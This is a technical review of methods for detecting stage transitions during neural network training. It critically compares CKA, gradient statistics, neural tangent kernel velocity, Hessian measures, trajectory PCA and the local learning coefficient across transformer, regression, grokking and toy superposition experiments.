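In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained small transformers to answer geometric questions about 5,075 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The networks saw only random ID numbers for the cities, never their coordinates, but learned representations from which a linear readout could recover the coordinates in most tasks. These representations formed in roughly the first 15% of training and then changed little, while the loss kept falling and accuracy kept rising.

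Park bases this on PCA pictures at six checkpoints. The paper uses CKA to compare separately trained networks, not checkpoints of one run, so the result doesn't show that CKA missed a change. The result may be correct about the maps and still miss a change elsewhere. Park took the activations at the end of each city's number, but the network produces its answer at later tokens. The network could have kept the same map and become better at calculating distances from it. Similarly, the networks that Kumar and Sankaranarayanan studied had useful features before their output layers used them well.

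PCA plots can also hide important differences. In another of Park's experiments, fine-tuning added 100 invented cities to a trained network. Some training tasks placed these cities on the existing map and others placed them off it. The difference looked subtle in two dimensions, but when a readout trained on the original cities estimated the new cities' coordinates, the errors were nearly ten times larger for cities placed off the map. Computing CKA between checkpoints at several layers and token positions would better test whether the representations had stopped changing.

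### Outliers, dominant directions and the choice of inputs

CKA can fall sharply when almost nothing has changed. Davari and colleagues prove that moving a single input's activations far enough from the rest drives the score towards

(1 / (n − 1)) · (‖x‖² / average squared length) · √D,

where x is that input's original centered activation vector and D is the effective number of dimensions the activations occupy. For an input of average length, with n = 10,000 and D = 100, the limit is 0.001, although the other 9,999 activation vectors are the same as before. The outlier doesn't have to move infinitely far for this to matter. In this example, a shift of about 30 times the typical length already lowers CKA to about 0.7.

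Davari and colleagues also trained networks to produce high or low CKA scores without substantially changing the networks' behaviour. Outliers also occur in networks that weren't trained to manipulate the score. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work that traced blocks in layer-by-layer heatmaps of large networks to a few dominant inputs. A researcher who finds a block in a checkpoint heatmap should therefore check that it remains after removing the inputs with the largest activations.

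Unequal scaling can also cause false alarms. If a network multiplies one of two equal features by ten and its next layer divides that feature by ten, the function is unchanged, but CKA falls to 0.71, the same score as if one of the features had disappeared. Irrelevant noise can also lower CKA. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding enough noise in enough dimensions can reduce CKA to the order of √(k/P), where k is the number of dimensions the original representation occupies and P is the number of inputs.

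CKA depends mostly on high-variance directions, so weak features barely affect it. When Raju removed only the leading principal component from a set of representations, CKA with the originals fell to 0.27. Davari and colleagues cite a finding that removing low-variance components hardly affected CKA, even when it significantly reduced how well a simple classifier could read information from the representation.

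Some of these problems have partial remedies. Corrected estimators reduce the bias from small samples, although *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) points out that CKA has no unbiased estimator. The alternative it proposes omits the normalization for scale and is more accurate when data are scarce, but it would count uniform growth in activations as a change. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proposes a canonical version of CKA that removes the effects of unequal scaling and of duplicated or redundant features. This would prevent the false alarm in the scaling example, but anyone using it to detect stages would still need to test it on checkpoints from a run with a known transition.

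Researchers should also fix the inputs and the version of CKA in advance. In a comparison of vision models, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that most versions needed about 10,000 images to give stable results, and one that emphasized local similarities needed 30,000. The kind of input also matters, as the scores of 0.63 and 0.89 for Granite's final layer show, and adding more inputs of the same kind doesn't help researchers choose the right one. Computing CKA directly requires holding a layer's activations for the whole dataset in memory, so *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) estimated it from small batches instead.

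CKA's emphasis on strong directions has a principled defence. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* found that two independently trained networks share mainly their high-variance directions, so weak directions may often be accidents of a particular run. Raju also cites a result that CKA measures how well the best linear readouts of two representations agree, averaged over many possible tasks. If so, a score near 1 is good evidence that most of what a linear readout could extract has stayed the same. But a new skill may depend on only one of those readouts, and its feature usually starts out weak. When a new feature has grown to half the amplitude of a single existing one, CKA with the original checkpoint is still 0.97.

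## The case for gradients, measured by norms, noise and conflict between examples

Training already computes a gradient at every step, whereas an LLC estimate or a CKA score takes extra computation at every checkpoint. The gradient also largely determines how the parameters change next, so if a network is about to reorganize, its gradients might change before its representations or outputs do.

### Norm, noise and conflict

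Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on training example i, and g the average over all N examples. The gradient norm is the length of g. Gradient noise is the variation between gradients computed on different data, and the covariance matrix

K = (1/N) Σ (gᵢ − g)(gᵢ − g)ᵀ

describes it in full. The trace of K is the total variance, and its largest eigenvalue is the variance along the noisiest direction. Two examples are in gradient conflict when their gradients point more than 90 degrees apart, so that a small step that lowers the loss on one raises it on the other.

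Suppose the gradients from two examples each have length 1 and point 170 degrees apart. Their average has length cos 85°, or about 0.09, and their total variance is about 0.99. Two gradients of length 0.09 that point the same way have an average of the same length, but no variance. The network then has little left to learn from either example, whereas in the first case both gradients are still large and nearly cancel. A researcher needs to measure the noise as well as the norm of the average to tell the two cases apart.

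With many examples, the average gradient can also be very small without any conflict between them. If 10,000 gradients of length 1 are all at right angles to each other, their average has length 0.01.

Training produces the gradient norm as a by-product. Noise takes little extra computation to measure when several processors share a batch, because each computes a gradient on its own part before they average the results. Conflict between individual examples takes much more computation to measure, because ordinary training code adds up the examples' gradients without storing them separately. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* that a separate gradient for every token requires about 1,000 times as much computation as the usual gradient.

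### The break-even point

Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020), in *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, linked gradient noise to sharpness. In their simplified model, the sharpness h and the largest eigenvalue of K rise together until training becomes unstable along the steepest direction. With a learning rate η and random batches of S examples, training is stable as long as

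(1 − ηh)² + η²s²(N − S) / (S(N − 1)) ≤ 1,

where s is the standard deviation of the curvature along that direction from one example to another. The break-even point is the first step at which the left side reaches 1. If every batch is the whole training set, the second term disappears and the break-even point comes at a sharpness of 2/η, the edge of stability. Smaller batches bring it forward. For a learning rate of 0.01, an s of 300 and a large training set, it comes at a sharpness of 195 with batches of 100 and at 132 with batches of 10.

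The model predicts that neither the sharpness nor the noise will later exceed its value at the break-even point, so a larger learning rate should lower the peaks of both. Jastrzębski and colleagues tested this on a small image classifier.

| Learning rate | 2/η | Peak sharpness | Peak eigenvalue of K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 26.27 | 0.68 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 211.17 | 3.30 |

The peaks came early, when the network classified about 60% of its training images correctly. The noise also reached a lower peak at higher learning rates in several other networks, including the language model BERT during fine-tuning.

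The break-even point marks where the optimizer starts to limit the curvature. It helps in choosing a learning rate but, like the plateau in sharpness, is weak evidence of a new stage. By definition, a run can have only one break-even point, and the noise doesn't always rise before it. When Jastrzębski and colleagues added batch normalization, which rescales the activations in each layer, the noise started high and fell at all but the lowest learning rate.

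### The slowing of the neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel uses gradients of the network's outputs instead of its loss. For two inputs x and x′ it is

κ(x, x′) = J(x) J(x′)ᵀ,

where J(x) holds the derivatives of the outputs on x with respect to every parameter. The kernel measures how much a small training step on x′ affects the outputs on x. If it stayed constant, training would amount to fitting a linear model to fixed features, so a changing kernel is a sign that the network is still learning features. Kernel distance is 1 minus the cosine between the kernel matrices at two checkpoints, and kernel velocity is that distance divided by the time between them.

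*Deep learning versus kernel learning* (Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) measured the kernel's velocity in image classifiers, using checkpoints 0.4 epochs apart. The velocity dropped steeply during the first two to three epochs and then stayed low but nonzero. The researchers also copied the network at various epochs, finished training both copies on different random batches, and measured the error along the straight line between the two final sets of weights. A barrier of high error separated copies made at the start, but it had almost vanished for copies made after two to three epochs. The kernel therefore slowed at about the time the order of the data stopped determining which region of low loss the network would end up in.

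*New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* reports a similar change under a much smaller disturbance. In its experiments, two identical copies of a network trained on the same batches, but the parameters of one were shifted by 10⁻⁷ at a chosen step. In the classifier VGG-16, a shift before about step 2,500 could lead to a high barrier between the copies later in training and different answers on many test images. Later shifts had far less effect. In a second classifier, ResNet-20, this turning point and the slowing of the kernel both occurred between steps 100 and 500.

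Both studies found that useful learning continued after this early transition. Fort and colleagues froze the kernel at different epochs and trained the resulting linear model. A kernel from epoch 3 or 4 cut the error to a third or less of the initial kernel's, but only kernels from epochs 30 to 90 matched the fully trained network. The velocity was level throughout that period, so it would not have revealed any stages within it.

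The level velocity may not mean steady progress either. In *New Evidence*, the later kernel distances between neighbouring checkpoints had the same upper limit however far apart the checkpoints were. The distance from a fixed reference checkpoint also rose and then levelled off. The kernel seems to have kept changing within a narrow region, which the paper calls a cone. Dividing a bounded distance by a longer interval gives a lower velocity, so the measured velocity would depend partly on how often the researchers saved checkpoints.

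### Loss deceleration in language models

Mircea and colleagues found an early transition in language models too. They trained six models with 14 million to 472 million parameters for 262,144 steps. On logarithmic axes, each loss curve follows a straight line, bends at around step 5,000 and then follows a much shallower line. For the smallest model, the fitted slopes imply that doubling the number of steps cut the loss by about 11% before the bend and 1% after it. They call this slowdown loss deceleration and dated it by fitting a curve with exactly one break, so their method could not have found a second transition.

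To explain the bend, they compared each token's loss at step t with its loss at step 2t. Let M be the average size of these changes, ignoring their signs, and let D be the share that cancels out:

D = 1 − |Σ Δℓᵢ| / Σ |Δℓᵢ|,

where Δℓᵢ is the change in loss on token i. The size of the change in the average loss is then exactly M(1 − D). If one token improves by 1 and another worsens by 0.9, M is 0.95 and D is about 0.95, so the average improves by only 0.05. During the deceleration, M fell from 0.75 to 0.5 and D rose from 0.5 to 0.95. Improvement therefore slowed by a factor of 15, of which smaller changes account for 1.5 and cancellation for 10.

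This is good evidence that progress on some tokens increasingly came with losses on others. Mircea and colleagues attribute the cancellation to gradients that become "systematically opposed", but the evidence for this is weaker. They applied the formula for D to the tokens' gradients, one parameter at a time, using a proxy that needs less computation and that they checked against true token gradients in models of up to 144 million parameters. The result peaked around the deceleration, but it was already high at the start of training, which surprised them. This may be partly statistical, because the formula gives roughly 1 − 1/√N for N unrelated gradients, or 0.97 for 1,000 tokens. A value near 1 therefore doesn't distinguish opposing gradients from unrelated ones.

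The bend may mark the point where a model has learned most of what helps nearly all tokens, such as which words are common. It may also be related to in-context learning. Models trained on longer sequences pulled ahead only after the bend, and Mircea and colleagues suggest that the ability to use the extra context emerges then. They didn't track induction heads, so it is unclear whether these form at the same time as the bend.

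### Gradient signals of later transitions

Research on grokking has produced gradient signals that change later in training. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu (2026) takes a step on one batch and then on another, repeats this from the same starting point in the opposite order, and measures the distance between the two results. Xu then divides this distance by the lengths of the two steps. The resulting number is zero if the loss has no curvature, so it reflects the Hessian as well as the gradients. Each measurement takes four gradients, and Xu uses the median of nine.

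Xu trained a transformer with about 290,000 parameters on six arithmetic operations. It grokked four of them, reaching 90% test accuracy after 1,900 to 3,400 steps on average, and its sensitivity to batch order began to rise 600 to 1,600 steps before it reached 90%. But this sensitivity also rose 30- to 50-fold on the two operations where test accuracy never exceeded 78%, so a rise did not guarantee that grokking would follow.

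*Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) instead computes a dimension from cascades in the gradients. This dimension averaged 1.12 before grokking and 0.92 after, and it stayed above 1 in runs that never grokked. The before-and-after comparison aligns runs by the epoch at which each one grokked, which is known only afterwards. A companion paper, *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026), argues that the dimension reflects the geometry of the gradients rather than the network's architecture.

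These experiments show that gradient signals can also detect transitions late in training, but each run had only one late transition to find. None of the studies reports a sequence of later boundaries like the one Hoogland and colleagues derived from the LLC. POLCA comes closest, since it uses each example's gradient to separate skills learned at different times.

### Separating the model from the training settings

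Gradient statistics depend directly on the settings of a training run. The learning rate is the clearest example because it affects the break-even point. Fort and colleagues therefore repeated their experiment with a constant learning rate, and the kernel's change still slowed early. Mircea and colleagues kept the rate constant after a short warm-up, then repeated their runs with a gradual decay. The bend in the loss remained but came 700 to 1,400 steps earlier. With the Muon optimizer, it came at step 1,569, compared with 5,650 for AdamW in the same setup. The deceleration seems to be a robust feature of language-model training, but its timing depends partly on the training settings.

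Batch size affects even the gradient norm. The squared norm of a batch's gradient is on average ‖g‖² plus the trace of K divided by the batch size. If g has length 1 and the trace is 1,000, the typical norm for the same network is 3.3 with batches of 100 and 1.4 with batches of 1,000. Measuring with one batch size throughout avoids this problem. When Jastrzębski and colleagues did this, networks trained on batches of 10 had a peak total variance of 5.56, against 10.86 for batches of 100. Because the measuring batches were the same size, this difference came from the networks rather than the sampling. Alternatively, the dot product of the gradients from two independent batches equals ‖g‖² on average, whatever the batch size.

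Many training runs also clip gradients, shrinking any whose norm exceeds a set limit. Xu's limit was 1. A norm recorded after clipping would then stay at 1 even if the true norm rose from 1 to 10, so researchers should record the norm before clipping.

Weight decay creates the opposite problem, because it moves the parameters even when the gradient is zero. In the theory presented in *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026), a network that has memorized its training data has almost no gradient left, and weight decay alone shrinks its weights until the training loss rises slightly and the gradient returns. According to the theory, this period accounts for most of the delay before grokking. At Xu's learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 1, the weights would halve in about 700 steps with a gradient of zero. Recording the movement due to weight decay separately would show when this is happening.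 Training without weight decay is a less useful control, because it may prevent the transition, and Xu used such runs as examples that don't grok.

A series of unusually difficult batches can also cause a false alarm by raising the gradient norm. Computing gradients on the same examples at every checkpoint avoids this, and repeating the run with the data in a different order tests whether a boundary depends on that order. Changes in checkpoint spacing can cause false alarms too. In early experiments by Mircea and colleagues, D dropped abruptly whenever the interval between checkpoints became ten times longer.

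A researcher can apply most of these controls by recomputing gradients at saved checkpoints, with fixed examples, a fixed batch size and no clipping. This takes extra compute, but one pass over a modest set of examples still requires much less than an LLC estimate.

Recomputing gradients doesn't remove the effect of the settings on the training path. To test this effect, a developer could restart the run from a checkpoint before the suspected boundary and change one setting, such as delaying a cut in the learning rate by 1,000 steps. If the boundary also moves by 1,000 steps, the cut triggered it, though the network may still have reorganized in response.

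## Do the signals agree when measured on the same run?

Each signal described so far has detected at least one transition, but usually in an experiment that its proponents designed around it. A fair comparison requires computing several signals on the same network and scoring them against the same events. The in-context linear regression model with the five LLC stages is the most useful case because three signals are available for it.

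### Three signals on one regression model

*The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the study that defined those stages, also applied PCA to the model's outputs across checkpoints and computed the trace and largest eigenvalues of the model's Hessian. The LLC boundaries were at steps 1,000, 40,000, 126,000 and 320,000 of a 500,000-step run.

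The researchers looked for what they call forms in the PCA results. They smoothed the path of the outputs and plotted its first three components against each other in pairs. A form is a step at which the path either orbits or turns sharply around one common point in all three plots. The path is briefly orbiting a point when the circles that best fit the curve at neighbouring steps are almost the same and centred on that point. The researchers found forms at steps 2,500, 34,500, 106,100 and 168,900. They matched the first three to the LLC boundaries at 1,000, 40,000 and 126,000, and suggested that the last one might divide stage LR4 in two. They found no form near step 320,000.

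The Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues levelled off at around step 20,000, while the LLC kept rising until step 40,000. They levelled off again at around step 120,000, while the LLC kept falling until step 320,000. In a later version of the study, Hoogland and colleagues concluded that the Hessian does not reveal three of the four LLC boundaries. The one it does reveal is presumably the boundary at step 126,000, since no other lies close to either plateau. The first version had instead cited both plateaus as evidence for boundaries near those steps.

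The LLC defined the boundaries, so the Hessian's one match in four measures only its agreement with the LLC. If the Hessian's two plateaus were the reference instead, the LLC would match one of the two and miss the other. Judging the accuracy of either signal requires other evidence of what changed in the network.

| LLC boundary | PCA form | Hessian plateau | Other evidence of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
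| 1,000 | 2,500 | none | strong |
| none | none | about 20,000 | good |
| 40,000 | 34,500 | none | weak |
| 126,000 | 106,100 | about 120,000 | good |
| none | 168,900 | none | unclear |
| 320,000 | none | none | some |

The boundary at step 1,000 has the best support. During LR1, the network learned to predict zero regardless of the examples. The mean square of its predictions fell to a minimum of 0.1, below the variance of the noise in the data, slightly after the boundary. The network then began to use the examples, a real change that did not show up in the Hessian.

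The boundary at 40,000 has much less support. On unusually large inputs, the network's predictions drifted towards zero between about steps 23,000 and 80,000, then moved away from zero and got worse between about 75,000 and 130,000. The first change spans the boundary, and the second starts long after it. Most of the output layer's weights collapsed only in the second part of LR3. The LLC peaks at 40,000, but little else starts or stops there, so missing this boundary counts less against the Hessian.

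The change on large inputs ended close to the boundary at 126,000. After that boundary, the collapse of the normalization weights spread from the output layer to earlier layers. All three signals show a change in this region. The evidence for a boundary at 320,000 is mainly that performance on unusual inputs stayed roughly constant afterwards. If that counts as a stage boundary, neither PCA nor the Hessian detected it.

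The Hessian's plateau near step 20,000 counts as a false positive if the LLC is the reference, but other measurements show that the network did change around then. The network can roughly estimate the hidden vector from the first four examples and refine that estimate with the next four. The benefit from the later examples stopped growing at around step 23,000, while the benefit from the earlier ones kept growing for the rest of training. Several normalization layers also began to change about halfway through LR2, which is near step 20,000. Hoogland and colleagues proposed further divisions of LR2 at roughly steps 4,000 and 23,000. Loosening the tolerance in their slope rule also produces several more candidate boundaries, so the missing LLC boundary may be due to the rule rather than the curve.

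How well PCA and the Hessian agree with the LLC depends on what counts as a match. PCA seems to agree much better, matching three boundaries to the Hessian's one. But the form at step 2,500 comes two and a half times as far into training as the boundary at 1,000, and the form at 106,100 comes almost 20,000 steps before its boundary. The table below applies the same tolerance to both signals and lets each mark match only one boundary. The tolerance is a ratio because later stages are longer.

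| Largest allowed ratio between mark and boundary | Matched by PCA | Matched by the Hessian | Share of the run within tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 19% |
| 1.2 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 36% |
| 2.5 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 97% |

At the strictest tolerance, the Hessian does better than PCA. At the loosest, PCA matches every boundary, but so would almost any set of marks. No single tolerance reproduces the researchers' own matching, which pairs 2,500 with 1,000 (a ratio of 2.5) but not 168,900 with 320,000 (a ratio of 1.9). They located the LLC boundaries first and then used the forms to corroborate them, so they already knew the boundaries when they placed the PCA marks.

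### Two signals on a small language model

The signals agree more clearly in the two-layer language model. Its LLC boundaries are at steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000, and Hoogland and colleagues found PCA forms at steps 7,000 and 17,700. Both forms are within a factor of 1.1 of a boundary. Two steps chosen at random from the 50,000-step run would both be that close to a boundary less than 2% of the time.

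PCA missed the boundaries at 900 and 8,500. The evidence for the one at 900 is stronger, because the model matched the frequencies of token pairs most closely there, only 0.3 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information) short of a perfect match. The evidence for the one at 8,500 is less clear. The scores of the heads that later become induction heads begin to rise only after that boundary, but the scores of the previous-token heads rise on both sides of it.

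The random-walk baseline weakens the PCA evidence in this model. The first three components account for 56%, 15% and 7% of the variance, compared with 61%, 15% and 7% in a long random walk. Hoogland and colleagues recognize this problem and treat the curves of a random walk as the null hypothesis. Forms are a stricter test than shares of variance, because the components of a random walk turn at different times. The form at step 7,000 is the stronger evidence, since components 2 and 3 both turn near it. The form at step 17,700 is weaker because, by the researchers' own check, only component 3 turns there, and component 3 of an evenly sampled 50,000-step random walk would turn near step 16,700 anyway. This form is close to the end of LM4, when the induction heads had formed, but that could be partly a coincidence.

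The turn at step 7,000 has some support from much larger models. Olsson and colleagues had earlier seen the same turn in the first two principal components in transformers with up to 13 billion parameters. They had far fewer checkpoints, so the turn looked like a sharp corner. They worked before the LLC estimator existed, so they could not test whether the two signals agree at that scale. Carroll and colleagues used both PCA and the LLC on their family of regression transformers, and the LLC spiked near the PCA turn in some runs but not in others.

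### Fifty-three measures and one detection rule

The comparisons above use level stretches to detect changes in the LLC and the Hessian but forms for PCA, so some of the disagreement could come from the different detection rules. *Tracking Training Phases in Compositional Learning with Task-Agnostic Measures* avoids this problem by applying the same rule to 53 measures, all computed from a network's parameters, representations or outputs without any knowledge of how it solves the task.

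The rule is a Gaussian hidden Markov model. It assumes that at every checkpoint, training is in one of a few unobserved states, and that the measured values in each state follow a normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation. Between one checkpoint and the next, training stays in its state or moves to another with fixed probabilities. An algorithm finds the means, standard deviations and probabilities that make the observed curve most likely. The fitted model is then used to compute the most probable sequence of states, and each change of state in that sequence is a boundary.

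Suppose the typical values are 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, both with a spread of 0.2, and the chance of leaving either state between checkpoints is 5%. A checkpoint with a value of 0.6 fits state 2 about 12 times better than state 1. But if its neighbours are all near 0, assigning it to state 2 requires a change into that state and another back, which makes the sequence about 360 times less likely. The model therefore treats one such checkpoint, or two in a row, as noise. Three in a row fit state 2 about 1,800 times better, so the model marks a change.

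This rule resists noise well and suits measures that jump from one level to another, but it is less suitable for measures that drift. If a curve rises steadily throughout, a two-state model still splits it near the middle. Unlike the slope rule, this rule marks the rise between two level stretches, not the stretches themselves.

The researchers tested the measures on modular addition, the usual task in studies of grokking, and on a multilingual version of it. In the multilingual version, they could control how much successive transitions overlapped by changing each language's share of the training data. According to the abstract, prediction entropy, PCA effective dimension and the LLC were most consistently among the top performers. The researchers did not use the LLC to set up these transitions, so its performance here is better evidence for it than a match with stage boundaries drawn using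 the LLC would be.

Prediction entropy measures how widely a network spreads its probability over the possible answers. If pᵢ is the probability of answer i, it is

−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

With 113 possible answers, the entropy is 4.7 when all are equally likely and about 0.1 when one has 99% of the probability and the others share the rest. Computing it requires only forward passes, not the right answers. Yet this simple output statistic is in the same leading group as the LLC, which requires a sampler with several settings to tune.

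PCA effective dimension is easy to confuse with trajectory PCA. It usually describes how many directions one set of activations occupies. A common formula is

(Σλₖ)² / Σλₖ²,

where λₖ is the variance along component k. Two components with equal variance give 2, and a second component with a hundredth of the first one's variance gives 1.02. Each checkpoint then has its own value, whereas trajectory PCA needs the whole path. The measure's high ranking is therefore no evidence that turning points in a PCA trajectory mark transitions.

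When transitions overlapped, the hidden Markov model recovered the phases less well, both from all 53 measures and from validation accuracy alone. Accuracy records what the network has learned, so much of the difficulty probably lies in the hidden Markov model, as the researchers suspect. This is probably because the model can identify a middle state only if the curve stays level for a while between two transitions. If the network starts learning one language before it has finished another, the curve may go from its first level to its last without levelling off. The slope rule would then fail too, because it needs a level stretch to mark.

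The researchers note that transitions naturally overlap when models acquire capabilities in close succession. Language models learn many skills at once, so this failure is probably more relevant to them than the better results on separate transitions. A high rank among the 53 measures is also only relative, so it doesn't show that any of them places boundaries accurately enough to be useful.

### The same ranking with different timing

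Two signals can agree about which of two networks has the more degenerate solution but disagree about when training changed. In *NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD*, Saghir, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) trained small fully connected and convolutional image classifiers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with two optimizers, and estimated the LLC and the Hessian trace after every epoch.

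Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the parameters directly against the gradient. Natural gradient descent (NGD) first multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how strongly the network's output probabilities respond to changes in the parameters:

Δw = −η F⁻¹ ∇L,

where η is the learning rate and ∇L the gradient of the loss. Near a minimum that fits the data well, F is close to the Hessian. Suppose the loss has curvatures of 20 and 1 along two directions and the parameters are one unit from the minimum in each. SGD moves 20 times as far along the steep direction as along the shallow one, while NGD moves equally far along both. Saghir and colleagues therefore expected NGD to avoid very flat regions and end at less degenerate solutions.

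The LLC estimate and the Hessian trace both supported this, since each was higher with NGD. The LLC result held over a range of network sizes. When the researchers made NGD more like SGD by smoothing F towards a multiple of the identity matrix, the LLC estimate fell.

For both optimizers, the LLC estimate levelled off during training, while the Hessian trace kept falling. The slope rule would mark a boundary on the LLC curve but might mark none on the trace. These classifiers also trained on cross-entropy loss, so the fall in the trace may reflect only the network's growing confidence, as with the late fall in sharpness described earlier.

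Agreement on the ranking of two optimizers is also weak evidence that two signals measure the same thing, because unrelated measures would rank a pair the same way half the time. Repeating the comparison at different network sizes shows that the result is stable, but it adds little evidence because the same confounding factor could raise both signals at every size.

Saghir and colleagues also tracked the LLC estimate across a deliberate switch of optimizer. They trained a network with SGD until the loss had dropped and the estimate had stabilized, then continued training one copy with NGD and another with SGD. The estimate often rose in the NGD copy, while in the SGD copy it stayed level or rose more slowly. Where it didn't rise much with NGD at first, a higher NGD learning rate made it rise faster and level off at a higher value.

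The control kept SGD but raised its learning rate a hundredfold. The updates became much larger, and the training and validation losses fell sharply, but the LLC estimate did not rise. Update size and the LLC therefore disagree about this event. The LLC result is informative because it implies that the sampled neighbours' average loss fell at least as much as the checkpoint's own, as it did in LR3 and LR4. The researchers plotted update sizes, losses and LLC estimates for these runs but not the Hessian trace, so the experiment doesn't test whether the trace would have responded to the change of optimizer.

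### Comparisons at the level of attention heads

Wang and colleagues sorted the attention heads of a two-layer language model by behaviour, which provides a reference independent of the LLC, and found that the heads' LLC curves clustered in the same way. They also compared the refined LLC with Hessian-based measures and with ablation. This comparison tests whether a signal separates heads that do different things. It tests timing less directly, because the researchers assigned the head types at the end of training.

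The rank of the Hessian is the natural counterpart to the LLC at this level, since both are meant to reflect how many directions matter to the loss. But a comparison is hard to interpret because the measured rank depends on the cutoff below which an eigenvalue counts as zero. Saghir and colleagues point out that without a cutoff, the Hessian would almost certainly have full rank. A head with eigenvalues of 10, 1, 0.01 and 0.0001 has rank 2 with a cutoff of 0.1, rank 3 with a cutoff of 0.001 and rank 4 with a cutoff of 0.00001.

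A fixed cutoff also makes the rank depend on overall steepness. If all four eigenvalues grew tenfold during training and the cutoff stayed at 0.001, the smallest would be right at the cutoff, and slightly more growth would raise the rank from 3 to 4, even though the true LLC would not change. Whether the rank and LLC agree could therefore depend on the choice of cutoff. Two heads at the same checkpoint can also differ in overall steepness, so a cutoff that suits one may not suit the other.

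### Counting the agreements

The table lists the comparisons that bear on whole networks.

| Setting | Signals | Reference event | Agreement | Miss or disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context linear regression | Hessian trace and top eigenvalues, LLC | four LLC boundaries | 126,000 | 1,000; 40,000; 320,000; extra plateau near 20,000 |
| In-context linear regression | trajectory PCA, LLC | four LLC boundaries | 1,000; 40,000; 126,000, with a loose tolerance | 320,000; extra form at 168,900 |
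| Two-layer language model | trajectory PCA, LLC | four LLC boundaries | 6,500; 17,000 | 900; 8,500 |
| Modular addition, one or several languages | 53 measures | training phases of the task | prediction entropy, PCA effective dimension and LLC most consistently near the top | all measures worse when transitions overlap |
| Image classifiers | Hessian trace, LLC | none; SGD compared with NGD | both higher with NGD | LLC levels off while the trace keeps falling |
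| Image classifiers | update size, LLC | hundredfold rise in SGD's learning rate | none | update size rises, LLC does not |

Only the first three rows count boundaries. By the researchers' own matching, PCA agreed with the LLC at 5 of 8 boundaries and the Hessian at 1 of 4, for a total of 6 of 12. The total falls to 5 with a maximum ratio of 1.2 and to 3 with a maximum ratio of 1.1.

None of these totals can be used to estimate how often the signals agree in general. Even if the 12 comparisons were independent draws from all possible transitions, 6 matches would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 21% to 79%. They are far from independent, because they come from two small transformers and the regression model's four boundaries each count twice, once for each signal. The LLC is also the reference for all 12, so a change that the LLC did not detect, such as the one near step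 20,000, can only lower another signal's score.

The choice of settings also matters. Researchers picked in-context learning because they expected an obvious transition, and all 12 comparisons come from the group that proposed using the LLC to find stages. Agreement could be lower in a run with less distinct stages, or higher if someone tuned the Hessian detection rule as carefully as Hoogland and colleagues tuned theirs for the LLC. None of the 12 comparisons involves CKA or a gradient statistic, so even a precise rate would cover only three of the five kinds of signal.

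## Does a signal stay quiet when nothing is reorganizing?

To judge a signal, researchers also need to know how it behaves in runs where the transition doesn't happen, because a signal that moved all the time would move during every transition but couldn't show when one was happening. The toy model of superposition suits this test because many of its possible solutions are known exactly and it is small enough to train many times.

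### The polygons and their coefficients

Chen and colleagues gave the toy network six features and two hidden dimensions. In each input, one randomly chosen feature has a value between 0 and 1 and the other five are zero. They identified 18 families of critical points, each based on a square, a pentagon or a hexagon. They derived the exact learning coefficient for three of these families and compared it with estimates from the sampler.

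| Solution | Loss | Exact LLC | Estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, sixth feature ignored | 0.069 | 7 | 7.7 |
| Pentagon, constant guess for the sixth feature | 0.062 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| Hexagon | 0.048 | 8.5 | 9.0 |

Counting parameters explains the exact values. The network has two coordinates and a bias for each feature, which makes 18 parameters. Rotating the hexagon doesn't affect the loss, but changes in the other 17 directions do, so the LLC is 17/2. In the plain pentagon, the sixth feature's bias is negative and the network always outputs zero for it. That bias and the feature's two coordinates can vary within limits without affecting the loss, which leaves 14 directions and an LLC of 7. In the other pentagon, the network always outputs 1/12 for the sixth feature, its average value, and this fixes all three of the feature's parameters again.

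The LLC therefore rises by 1.5 when the network starts making a constant guess, the same amount as if it had learned to represent the sixth feature. Chen and colleagues saw this change in gradient training. It is a real change of solution, but a researcher looking for new features would count it as a false alarm. But a move from the constant guess to the hexagon would add a feature and cut the loss by 22% without changing the LLC.

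The pentagon-to-hexagon transition occurred in Bayesian learning. The free energy formula predicted it at a sample size of about 600, and posterior samples switched from pentagon to hexagon at sample sizes between 600 and 700. Chen and colleagues never saw the transition in gradient training, perhaps because it is unlikely at any one step.

They did see other transitions there, between variants of the square and from a square to a pentagon. They encouraged these transitions by starting each network near a square and training it for 4,500 epochs. At every transition, the LLC estimate jumped and the loss dropped. This is good evidence that the LLC responds to changes of solution, though the loss curve alone would have been enough to find the transitions.

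The paper provides weak evidence about false alarms. Only about a quarter of the 30 random seeds led to a transition, and the individual curves shown come from runs that had one. The other runs would have been natural controls, since they used the same network, data and sampler settings.

### Twenty seeds and a change of sparsity

A forum post from 2026 tested more directly, on the same kind of network, whether the LLC stays quiet when nothing is reorganizing, a question the larger studies mostly leave out. The post is one author's work in one toy setting and gives no formula for some of its main quantities, so its numbers need independent replication.

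The reference event was a jump in the effective rank of the weight matrix from about 1.81 to 2.00. Effective rank measures how evenly the network uses its two hidden dimensions. The author trained 20 networks that differed only in their random seed. About a quarter showed a clean plateau followed by a jump, and about a fifth stayed stuck in a poor solution. In the runs with a clean jump, the LLC was consistently higher at the jump than at randomly chosen steps of the same run.

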